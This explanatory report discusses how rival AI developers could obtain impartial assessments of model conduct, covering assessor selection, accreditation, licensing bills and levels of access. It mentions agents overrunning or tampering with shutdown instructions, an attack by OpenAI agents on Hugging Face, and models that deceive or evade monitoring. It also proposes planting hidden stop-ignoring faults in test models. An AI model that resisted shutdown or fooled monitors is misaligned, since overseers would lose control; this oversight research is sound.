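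The last row describes laziness more than corruption. An assessor paid a flat fee profits most by doing as little work as possible, so somebody has to check the work. In a *back-check*, a second assessor repeats a random sample of the first one's tests. If the checkers re-examine one assessment in five and catch nine out of ten false passes among those, a false pass has an 18 per cent chance of being exposed. That is slightly too low to keep an assessor honest if the developer chose them, but more than enough if they were assigned at random.

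A developer can get a misleading pass from honest assessors by secretly commissioning several assessments and publishing only the best. For example, a model might overrun in 1.2 per cent of runs when the shutdown rule permits 1 per cent. An assessment of 3,000 runs would find 36 overruns on average, but if the runs are independent, it has about an 18 per cent chance of finding no more than the permitted 30. With five assessments, the developer has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. The scheme can prevent this by requiring developers to register every assessment before it starts and by publishing all the results, including those from assessments stopped early.

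### What happened in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy on real auditors in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat already required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured and reported the plant's emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

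The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing arrangement, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new arrangement, a lottery assigned each plant its auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff did back-checks by repeating the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

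Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (roughly, soot and dust). The independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and the difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditor, so it did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

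Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a moderate effect. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

This is the best evidence on who should choose and pay assessors for competing AI developers, but it has limits. The researchers changed selection, payment, the size of the fee and the checking together, so the effect of the lottery alone is unknown. A designer who copies only the cheapest part may get much less. Back-checks also work best where a second measurement should match the first. Repeat counts of overruns in fixed test situations should match, as repeat readings from a chimney should, but two assessors may reasonably disagree about whether an answer was "objective".

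Most importantly, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish plants, but Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism for the Joint Commitment. Honest reports might still influence buyers and insurers who can read them.

### A government institute, and what happened at Boeing

A government could do the testing itself. Taxes can pay for the work, so its staff would not need contracts from developers, and a law can require every developer to cooperate. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) says that a government agency would ideally be able to do everything an independent evaluator does, and might eventually replace private evaluators altogether.

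Rivals have to believe that the institute treats every developer alike, and in the United States that has become harder to believe. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials of the US testing centre, CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Developers also have political ties. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this shows that anyone has skewed a test result, but a competitor that gave nothing, or that has quarrelled with the administration, would want more than an assurance of equal treatment.

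Anthropic's framework contains some protections. The agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its remedies in court. These protections would restrain how the agency penalises developers better than how it tests them. An institute could still choose harder tasks for a developer out of favour, so its results need back-checks as much as a private firm's do.

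Governments also run short of expert staff, and may then delegate assessment work to the company being assessed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Under a long-standing programme, Boeing employees did much of the certification on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

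A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure.

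The Boeing case differs from Gujarat, where auditors competed for clients by producing agreeable numbers, because Boeing had no market of assessors to choose from. The representatives had the skill, information and legal authority to certify its aircraft, but they worked for Boeing, and the crucial fact did not reach the FAA. Choosing among them by lottery would have changed nothing. It might have helped if they had worked for someone else and had to report such results directly to the FAA, and if the FAA had had enough engineers to ask about them.

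In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which raises a milder version of the problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

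Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that auditors with a desk and a badge at a developer will go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. A scheme could address both points by sending evaluators in for a fixed period, then moving them to another developer, and having colleagues who have never visited the company sign the verdict.

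### A common pool, and who decides

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels, an amount they compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period.

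Pooling the money removes the direct tie between an assessor and a client, but not the interest that all the developers share. Each would like its rivals to face a strict assessor, but all of them might be happy with a scheme in which everybody passes. If developers can leave the fund at any time, its managers will know that one embarrassing verdict could drive away a large contributor. Developers should therefore commit their contributions several years in advance, and buyers and insurers should have seats on the governing body. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. That is practical, but the forum should then have no part in picking assessors.

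Anthropic's framework includes several of these ideas. It uses "evaluator shopping" to mean seeking out the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The framework also mentions government or pooled funding, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff may take certain jobs.

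Most of these are options, however. The basic obligation is for each developer to "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator" within six months of the law's enactment, and that wording does not stop the developer from choosing and paying the evaluator. The evaluator would review a developer's reports on catastrophic risks, which is a different task from certifying conduct against a shared specification, but the same independence rules would suit both.

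OpenAI's proposal would let each developer choose its assessor. According to Fathom's June comparison, developers would hire their own third-party auditors, with no government-licensed evaluators and no protections for financial independence. Fathom, which promotes a rival model, calls this the weakest of the versions it compared. The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would replace these auditors with licensed private verifiers. Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, Anthropic's optional measures matter most, and a scheme for competing developers should make them compulsory. OpenAI's approach would need very good back-checks to compensate, and even then a developer could pick the honest assessor who interprets the specification most generously.

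Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Readers can inspect that reasoning, but a well-argued report may still reach the wrong result. Gujarat's method was better because it compared each auditor's readings with someone else's readings of the same plant. Assessors' results could be compared with someone else's results for the same model, at least where a requirement is measured by counting. Developers should have no vote in the ratings, since they would mark down the assessors who failed them.

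### Ties between assessors and developers

Most of the people who can assess advanced models know one another, and in 2026 those ties became a political dispute. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Critics singled out people at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and has reviewed Anthropic's own risk report. One complaint was about their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a serious danger.

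Another complaint concerned assessors' family and employment ties to developers. METR investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An employee had also left Anthropic to work at METR. METR says it takes no money from the leading developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that former employees of these companies are well suited to the work.

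An assessor who believes that AI is dangerous might be too strict, but being equally strict with everyone would give no competitor an advantage. Some models would still fail unfairly, which published failure rates and back-checks should reveal. It would be more serious if shared beliefs or friendships biased the assessor towards one developer. Several of Anthropic's early backers and employees had connections to effective altruism, so OpenAI or xAI could reasonably ask whether an assessor with similar connections would favor Anthropic. A scheme should require evidence of unequal treatment before excluding an assessor, because if opinions were enough, a developer could object to anyone who has publicly worried about AI.

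A marriage to a board member is simpler to handle. The assessor should disclose it and send somebody else. METR's explanation about timing helps, but a competitor can't know what the couple expected during the investigation, so the rule should also cover positions under discussion.

When developers compete, an assessor can gain from a result without having a stake in the company under review. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator should have no financial interest in "the developer", meaning the one under review. A former Anthropic employee who still owns shares in the company would meet that rule when assessing OpenAI, but would profit if OpenAI's model failed. A shared scheme needs the broader rule in the framework's later section on safeguards, which calls for evaluators to certify their independence from AI developers in general. Koivula and Tlaie point out that staff who leave AI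 companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so a strict rule would exclude many of the best people. Handing the shares to a trustee would not remove the conflict of interest, because the owner would still know which company they were in. Paying staff for the shares or letting them assign the shares to a charity might remove it.

Cooling-off periods address job offers, which are harder to detect than shareholdings. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. The Gujarat study did not test such periods, so it offers no evidence on whether they work. A long ban would also leave assessors out of date, because a person who spends two years away from advanced models will have missed several generations of them. A reasonable compromise is to bar assessors for a year from joining any developer whose model they have judged, and to pay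 them well enough that they can accept the restriction. Assessors recruited from a developer can teach colleagues how its systems work, but they should not judge that developer or its competitors for the first year.

Even with all this, a developer may distrust a particular assessor for reasons it can't prove. In arbitration, both sides can receive the same list of names and strike those they object to without explaining why. The fund could similarly draw a list of seven qualified assessors for each assessment. The developer under review would strike two, its competitors would jointly strike two, and a lottery would choose one of the remaining three. The developer will probably strike the strictest assessors and its competitors the most lenient, leaving assessors who fall in between.

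A developer's competitors should share one set of strikes, because if each had its own, five of them could empty the list of assessors. Names should also be struck afresh for each assessment, which keeps the developers' interests opposed. If developers struck names once a year from a permanent list, each would be choosing its own future assessor as well as its rivals', and they might all remove the strictest. Two developers could still trade favours, so after each verdict the fund should publish which assessors each developer struck.

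These remedies all require a fair number of capable assessors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that built the model, and few organisations could supply that. If only three can, each will soon meet every developer again, the lottery will offer less protection, and four strikes will leave nobody to choose from. A scheme that starts in 2027 may have to use a short list, no strikes and many back-checks at first, then add strikes as more assessors prove they can do the work.

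## Accrediting and licensing the assessors

Before a lottery can assign assessors, someone has to decide which assessors are eligible. Most industries use accreditation for this, and some work also requires a licence, which is legal permission that a government can refuse or take away. Governments often combine the two, as when a ministry licenses only accredited laboratories, but the American bills of 2026 would have the licensing authority examine assessors itself.

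### From application to surveillance

A firm that wants to assess models against the shutdown clause drafted earlier would apply to an accreditation body for a stated scope, such as counting overruns and tampering by agents that can run commands and edit files. "AI alignment" would be too broad a scope, because a firm that counts overruns well may be poor at judging whether an answer was objective. The firm may also ask for a flexible scope, which lets it replace test tasks without applying again, provided it validates the new ones. Assessors of AI models will need a flexible scope because developers soon learn what the old tasks look like.

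The accreditation body then reads the firm's documents, including its test methods, staff qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest. An examiner might notice that the firm has no procedure for runs on which its two judges disagree.

Next, the examiners watch the firm assess a real model, which accreditors call witnessing. They may also trace a figure in a finished report back to the raw logs. Witnessing can reveal problems that documents don't, such as a tired grader who approves the last 200 logs with little scrutiny. It also exposes a developer's confidential material to more outsiders, so the developer has to agree beforehand.

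The firm must correct any faults the examiners find. People who took no part in the examination then decide whether to accredit the firm, and the accreditation body publishes the scope of the accreditation. The body monitors the firm for as long as the accreditation lasts. The international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, allows at most two years between on-site assessments and five years before a full reassessment. Those intervals suit a laboratory that tests concrete, but an AI assessor may replace its judge model, its tools and half its staff within a year. A scheme should therefore require a visit every six months and after any change of judge model. If the firm's work gets worse, the accreditation body can narrow the scope of the accreditation, suspend it or withdraw it.

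Three standards govern this process.

| Standard | Applies to | Main requirements | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Stay impartial; sell neither consultancy nor the services they accredit; use competent examiners; keep examination and decision apart | Few people understand advanced models and have no ties to a developer |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Validate methods; trace measurements to a reference; state the uncertainty; compare results with other laboratories | There is no agreed reference to trace a failure rate to |
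| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Neither make the products they certify nor advise on them; keep evaluation and decision apart; accept any applicant within their scope | The product may change a week after the decision |

The firm in the example would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and to ISO/IEC 17065 for issuing certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 bans consultancy, which would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient certifier with advisory work. But neither standard prevents a developer from choosing and paying its assessor, so accredited firms could still compete by being lenient.

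Accreditation bodies examine one another. Every few years, a team from accreditation bodies in other countries visits each body, reads its files and watches its examiners carry out an assessment. A committee of peers then decides whether the body keeps its place in the global accreditation arrangement, under which members accept each other's accreditations. Like rival developers testing one another, the reviewers have a reason to be lenient, because their own bodies will be reviewed in turn. Reviewers from a country where nobody accredits AI testing may also be able to check the procedure but not the quality of the work.

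In the European Union, each country has a single national accreditation body, and the law forbids these bodies to compete. The United States has several that do compete, so assessors could shop for the most lenient accreditor, just as developers could shop for the most lenient assessor. A shared scheme should either name one accreditation body or require all of them to rely on the same practical test of competence.

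### Giving several assessors the same model

Laboratories already undergo *proficiency testing*, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. For AI, the sample would be a sealed model, meaning a frozen snapshot whose maker and expected result the assessors don't know. Each assessor might run the shutdown test in the reference harness and report how often the model overran.

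The organiser scores each result by

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the assessor's figure, *X* is the agreed failure rate and *σ* is the standard deviation that the organiser allows among competent assessors. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction requires an investigation. If the agreed rate is 3.0 per cent and *σ* is 0.8 percentage points, an assessor who reports 5.4 per cent gets

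*z* = (5.4 − 3.0) / 0.8 = 3.0

and must explain itself.

If the assessor did all 3,000 runs, chance can't plausibly explain its result. It found 162 overruns when it should have found about 90, and chance alone moves the rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The *σ* of 0.8 is larger because it also allows for differences in tasks and in how people read logs. The assessor may have counted a harmless step, such as saving a log file, as an overrun, or its harness may have delivered the stop instruction late. With only 300 runs, however, chance moves the rate by about one percentage point, and a competent assessor would receive at least a warning more than one time in ten. The organiser therefore has to fix the number of runs as well as the model.

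An assessor who reports 0.6 per cent gets a score of −3.0. That report is as far from the agreed rate as 5.4 per cent, but it is much more harmful because the shutdown clause permits overruns in only 1 per cent of runs. The assessor would therefore have passed a model that the one who reported 5.4 per cent would have correctly failed.

Smaller errors matter if they always go the same way. An assessor who scores −1.5 in every round never gets a warning, but developers would soon notice that it was lenient. Adding up the scores reveals the pattern. For an unbiased assessor, the sum of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of √*n*, so four scores of −1.5 give

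−6 / √4 = −3.0,

which is enough for an investigation.

Assessors will take more care over a sealed model if they know it is a test. The organiser can reduce this problem by sometimes having a cooperative developer submit the model as an ordinary commission. There is also a risk that assessors might compare notes before reporting. If the organiser gave some of them a variant with a different failure rate, that would expose anyone who copied.

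### Finding a reference value

The weak point in this calculation is the agreed rate of 3.0 per cent. An organiser who tests laboratories on lead in drinking water can add a weighed amount of lead, so the right answer is known before anyone measures. A model has no such fixed failure rate, because the rate depends on the tasks, the harness and how the clause is interpreted, and even capable judges disagree on the interpretation.

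The usual substitute is the participants' consensus, often their median result. This measures agreement, which matters to competing developers, but the majority can be wrong. Suppose seven of eight assessors use the same judge model, and it misses overruns that look like tidying up. The eighth has people read the logs and reports 5.4 per cent, and it gets the score of 3.0 even though it is the only one that is right. An organiser should therefore check the disputed logs before penalising any assessor.

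A better substitute is a model with a known planted fault. To test whether assessors can measure how often a fault occurs, the organiser could take a model that almost always obeys the stop instruction and add a hidden program that makes it ignore the instruction in a random 3 per cent of runs. The correct answer is then 3 per cent. To test whether they can detect a subtler fault, the organiser could train the model to misbehave only under certain conditions, such as when a task is nearly finished, and see which assessors notice.

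Planted faults also make it possible to estimate two probabilities that document review cannot establish: the probability *p* that an assessor fails a false claim and the probability *q* that it fails a true one. Together these determine whether developers do better by being honest. In the example at the beginning, *p* had to exceed *q* by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose an assessor receives 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones over several rounds, and fails 15 of the faulty ones and two of the sound ones. Then *p* is about 75 per cent, *q* is about 10 per cent, and the difference is 65 points, give or take 23, so the assessor is good enough for the example.

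Real faults may be harder to find than those an organiser plants to test assessors. Assessors could learn what kinds of fault an organiser tends to plant, which may not help them find faults that nobody designed. Training a fault into a model can also change its behaviour in other ways, so the organiser may not know everything that is wrong with it. A high score on planted faults is necessary for accreditation, but it doesn't guarantee that an assessor will find faults a developer has missed.

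For clauses that call for judgement, a panel of experts could grade a fixed set of logs, and its verdicts could serve as the answer key for testing assessors. This tests how an assessor reads a log but not whether it can design a situation that reveals a fault. If the panel is split on a case, the organiser should leave it out because there is no agreed answer.

### The licensing bills in Congress

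The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have created licensed "independent verification organizations". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which revised this part of the draft. Both texts concern catastrophic risk, which they define by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Everyday errors, such as an agent moving 12 files too many, fall far below these thresholds. Both texts also cover models that evade human control, but a licence under either would still be weak evidence that a verifier can assess everyday conduct.

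| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
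| If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It notifies the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, within seven days | It notifies the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend the model, within 72 hours |
| If a model the verifier assessed proves unacceptably risky | It loses its licence | It loses its licence unless it had reported the fault and an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to act |

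An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would check that developers corrected faults, and how it would keep up with new technology. The licensing authority would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. This resembles the document review in accreditation. The licensing rules listed in the two texts don't include witnessed assessments or proficiency tests, though both texts let the authority add other necessary rules. Both also let the authority order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would give back-checks a legal basis.

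Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that it chose private verifiers because they are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technologies as the developers. The June draft would also have raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing verifiers and lets them improve their methods instead of writing one testing method into law. This should help verifiers find new dangers, but it is less useful for comparing rival developers fairly, because each developer would hire its own verifier with its own benchmarks. The common standard is also loose. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could accept more risk from a more useful model.

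The July exception on revocation is a clear improvement. Under the June draft, a verifier could lose its licence even if it had reported a fault and the developer had ignored the report. Careful verifiers would avoid the riskiest developers, who most need them. But a verifier that relies on the exception must also show that it recommended an adequate remedy, which may tempt it to recommend every precaution it can think of.

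Both texts would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might apply, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the protection also weakens the incentive to be honest. In the earlier example, a verifier stood to gain $10 million from a false pass and lose $50 million if exposed, so it was better off being honest when the chance of exposure was above 20 per cent. If $30 million of that loss came from lawsuits that the law now blocks, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. The threat of losing its licence might make up the difference, if the authority is willing to revoke licences when there are few verifiers. The FRONTIER Act calls for a yearly Government Accountability Office report on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers, which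 would at least show how hard they are to replace.

The July text has a lower tier for developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result.

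Licensed verification would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first one with spare capacity received its licence. If the officials used all their time, about a year and a half would pass before anyone had to hire a verifier. The June draft would have required the first audits after one year, but its verification rules would have expired after three, leaving about two years to learn whether they worked.

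### Where the proposals stand

None of this is federal law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (*US HB9925*, LegiScan, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026).

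By 4 December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally signed on, though the two were still talking. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own new audit and verification duties, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It now competes with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also uses independent verifiers but requires approval before a developer may release an advanced model. It also competes with a draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

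Two states have taken smaller steps. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of licensed verification in April 2026, and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. In Connecticut, the state is to set safety outcomes, independent experts are to verify whether products meet them, and participating companies earn a signal they can show customers. Because the pilot concerns products, it could provide evidence about conduct as well as catastrophic risk. But the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

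### A standards authority run by developers

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies want to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The plan does not depend on Congress, and the authority would operate without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It does not appear to have launched by early December, and the September reports did not say how it would enforce its rules.

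The regulatory model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. The Cato Institute explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

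The developers' plan follows FINRA's model but has no federal supervisor. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version for AI in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in July for an industry-funded body with federal supervision. The Treasury Secretary helped develop a version under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Stan reports that the developers' hopes of federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

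The most obvious objection is capture, meaning that the body would serve the companies it oversees. The three founding developers would fund the body that decides which auditors may judge them, so an auditor that failed a founder's model might worry about its next renewal. In an essay quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis replies that funding must be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry" to pay for talent and computing power. He is probably right about the cost, but the founders could fix their contributions years ahead and give outsiders a majority on the board. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members.

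FINRA has critics even though it has a supervisor. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an article from the year before that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable. The 2026 article still supports one for AI, because ordinary federal rulemaking moves too slowly. Speed helps a body that must replace its tests every few months, but it matters more for writing tests than for deciding who may act as an auditor.

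Giving the authority more power would create a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power without supervision. A purely voluntary authority avoids this problem, but a developer that dislikes a verdict can leave.

Smaller developers worry about who will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The cost of assessment alone could exclude competitors. A $2 million assessment would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 4 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would solve most of that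 problem. Exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, only partly helps, because a hospital may still refuse to buy a model without a certificate.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, could lose more. A rule that a developer must be able to switch off every copy of its model would exclude them all, however well their models behave. The authority could instead certify the published snapshot and state that the certificate does not cover modified copies. The founders may object that a model is more dangerous if anyone can remove its safeguards. That is a fair argument about which models to release, but a poor reason to deny an open-weight developer a test of how its model behaves as published.

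Competition law is the hardest objection to dismiss, because American courts have held standards bodies liable when insiders used them against competitors. In a 1982 Supreme Court case, an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society about its safety code, and the committee's chairman gave an answer that cast doubt on a newcomer's device. The executive's company then used the answer to discourage customers from buying it, and the Court held the society liable. The shared AI specification would also need interpreting, and an employee of a founding company could do similar damage by ruling that a smaller rival's model "resists correction".

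Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by letting any developer join, balancing the membership of committees, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals to people with no stake in the result. A 2004 US law protects standards bodies that work this way from triple damages if they notify the antitrust agencies, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The authority should also keep to testing and interpretation. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported slowing AI development, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products is much harder to defend than an agreement on how to test them.

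Government supervision would also help protect an accrediting authority from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those commissions. An authority without a government supervisor could not rely on that argument. It could ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge the authority's plans, but a favourable answer would not stop an excluded competitor from suing.

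## Getting access and confirming which model was tested

Accreditation shows that an assessor can do the work but doesn't entitle it to any access. Most of what a careful assessor would want to examine is on the developer's servers, and the developer usually decides which model to hand over for testing. Competing developers need to know that the assessor saw enough and that it tested the model customers use.

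### What an assessor may need to see

Engineers grade access to a model by how much of its inner workings an outsider can see. With *black-box* access, the assessor sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds some intermediate information, such as the reasoning a model writes before it acts or the probabilities it gives to alternative words. *White-box* access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model does.

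The table applies these and other kinds of access to the shutdown clause drafted earlier.

| What the assessor can see or do | What it can then establish |
|---|---|
| Use the public interface | How often the model overruns in the test tasks |
| Read the model's reasoning | Whether the model considered dodging the instruction before it obeyed |
| Switch off the filters around the model | Whether the model itself complies, or depends on a filter that another customer may not have |
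| Use a version with little safety training | How well the model could evade a stop mechanism if its training failed |
| Train the model further | Whether a little extra training brings out behaviour that ordinary tests missed |
| Examine weights and internal activity | Exactly which file it tested, and perhaps whether the model treats tests differently |
| Read training records | Whether the developer trained the model on the test tasks |
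| Inspect internal deployments and computing records | Whether staff use versions that nobody has assessed |
| Interview staff and read decision logs | Whether anyone acts on alerts about overruns |

A certificate about conduct doesn't require the access described in every row. The 3,000 runs of the shutdown test require little more than the interface and complete logs. The lower rows are for claims that testing the product can't settle. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep versions for internal research, previews for partners, and variants trained for particular customers, some of which run in the customer's own data centre. An assessor needs the internal records to learn that these exist.

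### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that combine access, time and confidence. They published the estimates below in January 2026 and call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning and word probabilities; filters on and off; a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Achievable at once |
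| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud; faults in whatever the auditor did not sample | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
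| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware that proves what it is running; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. These evaluators assessed systems at a single point in time, and developers often updated the systems without letting anyone reassess them. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

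Level 1 has a serious weakness for competing developers, because the auditor doesn't check that the model it examined is the one in use until level 2. A scheme could fix this by adding a separate identity check at level 1, and some forms of this check are inexpensive. The scheme should also print the level on every certificate, so that buyers can tell whether an audit involved three weeks of black-box tests or six months with the developer's logs.

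A higher level isn't always worth the extra effort, because most clauses of a conduct specification don't have very high stakes. Finding out whether a model sometimes adds an unnecessary caveat to a business plan, for example, doesn't require hardware attestation. But Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high, and rivals are sceptical by default.

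### What developers offer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of work that outside assessors do for members of this industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some assessors confirm the developer's own results by rerunning tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning. Others test the model with their own methods or attack its safeguards. A third group provides expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

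The forum favours narrower access than Brundage and colleagues do. It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and lists weights and training data as property to protect. Under its approach, developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to the risk and to the confidence the audit is meant to provide. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

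The forum's report doesn't describe certification, and it expressly excludes broader auditing and assessments of legal compliance. Sharing only the minimum makes sense when the developer wants the answer, but when its competitors want it, the developer under review shouldn't decide what the minimum is. The shared specification should list the access each clause requires, with the same requirements for every developer, and a developer that withholds that access should get no certificate for that clause.

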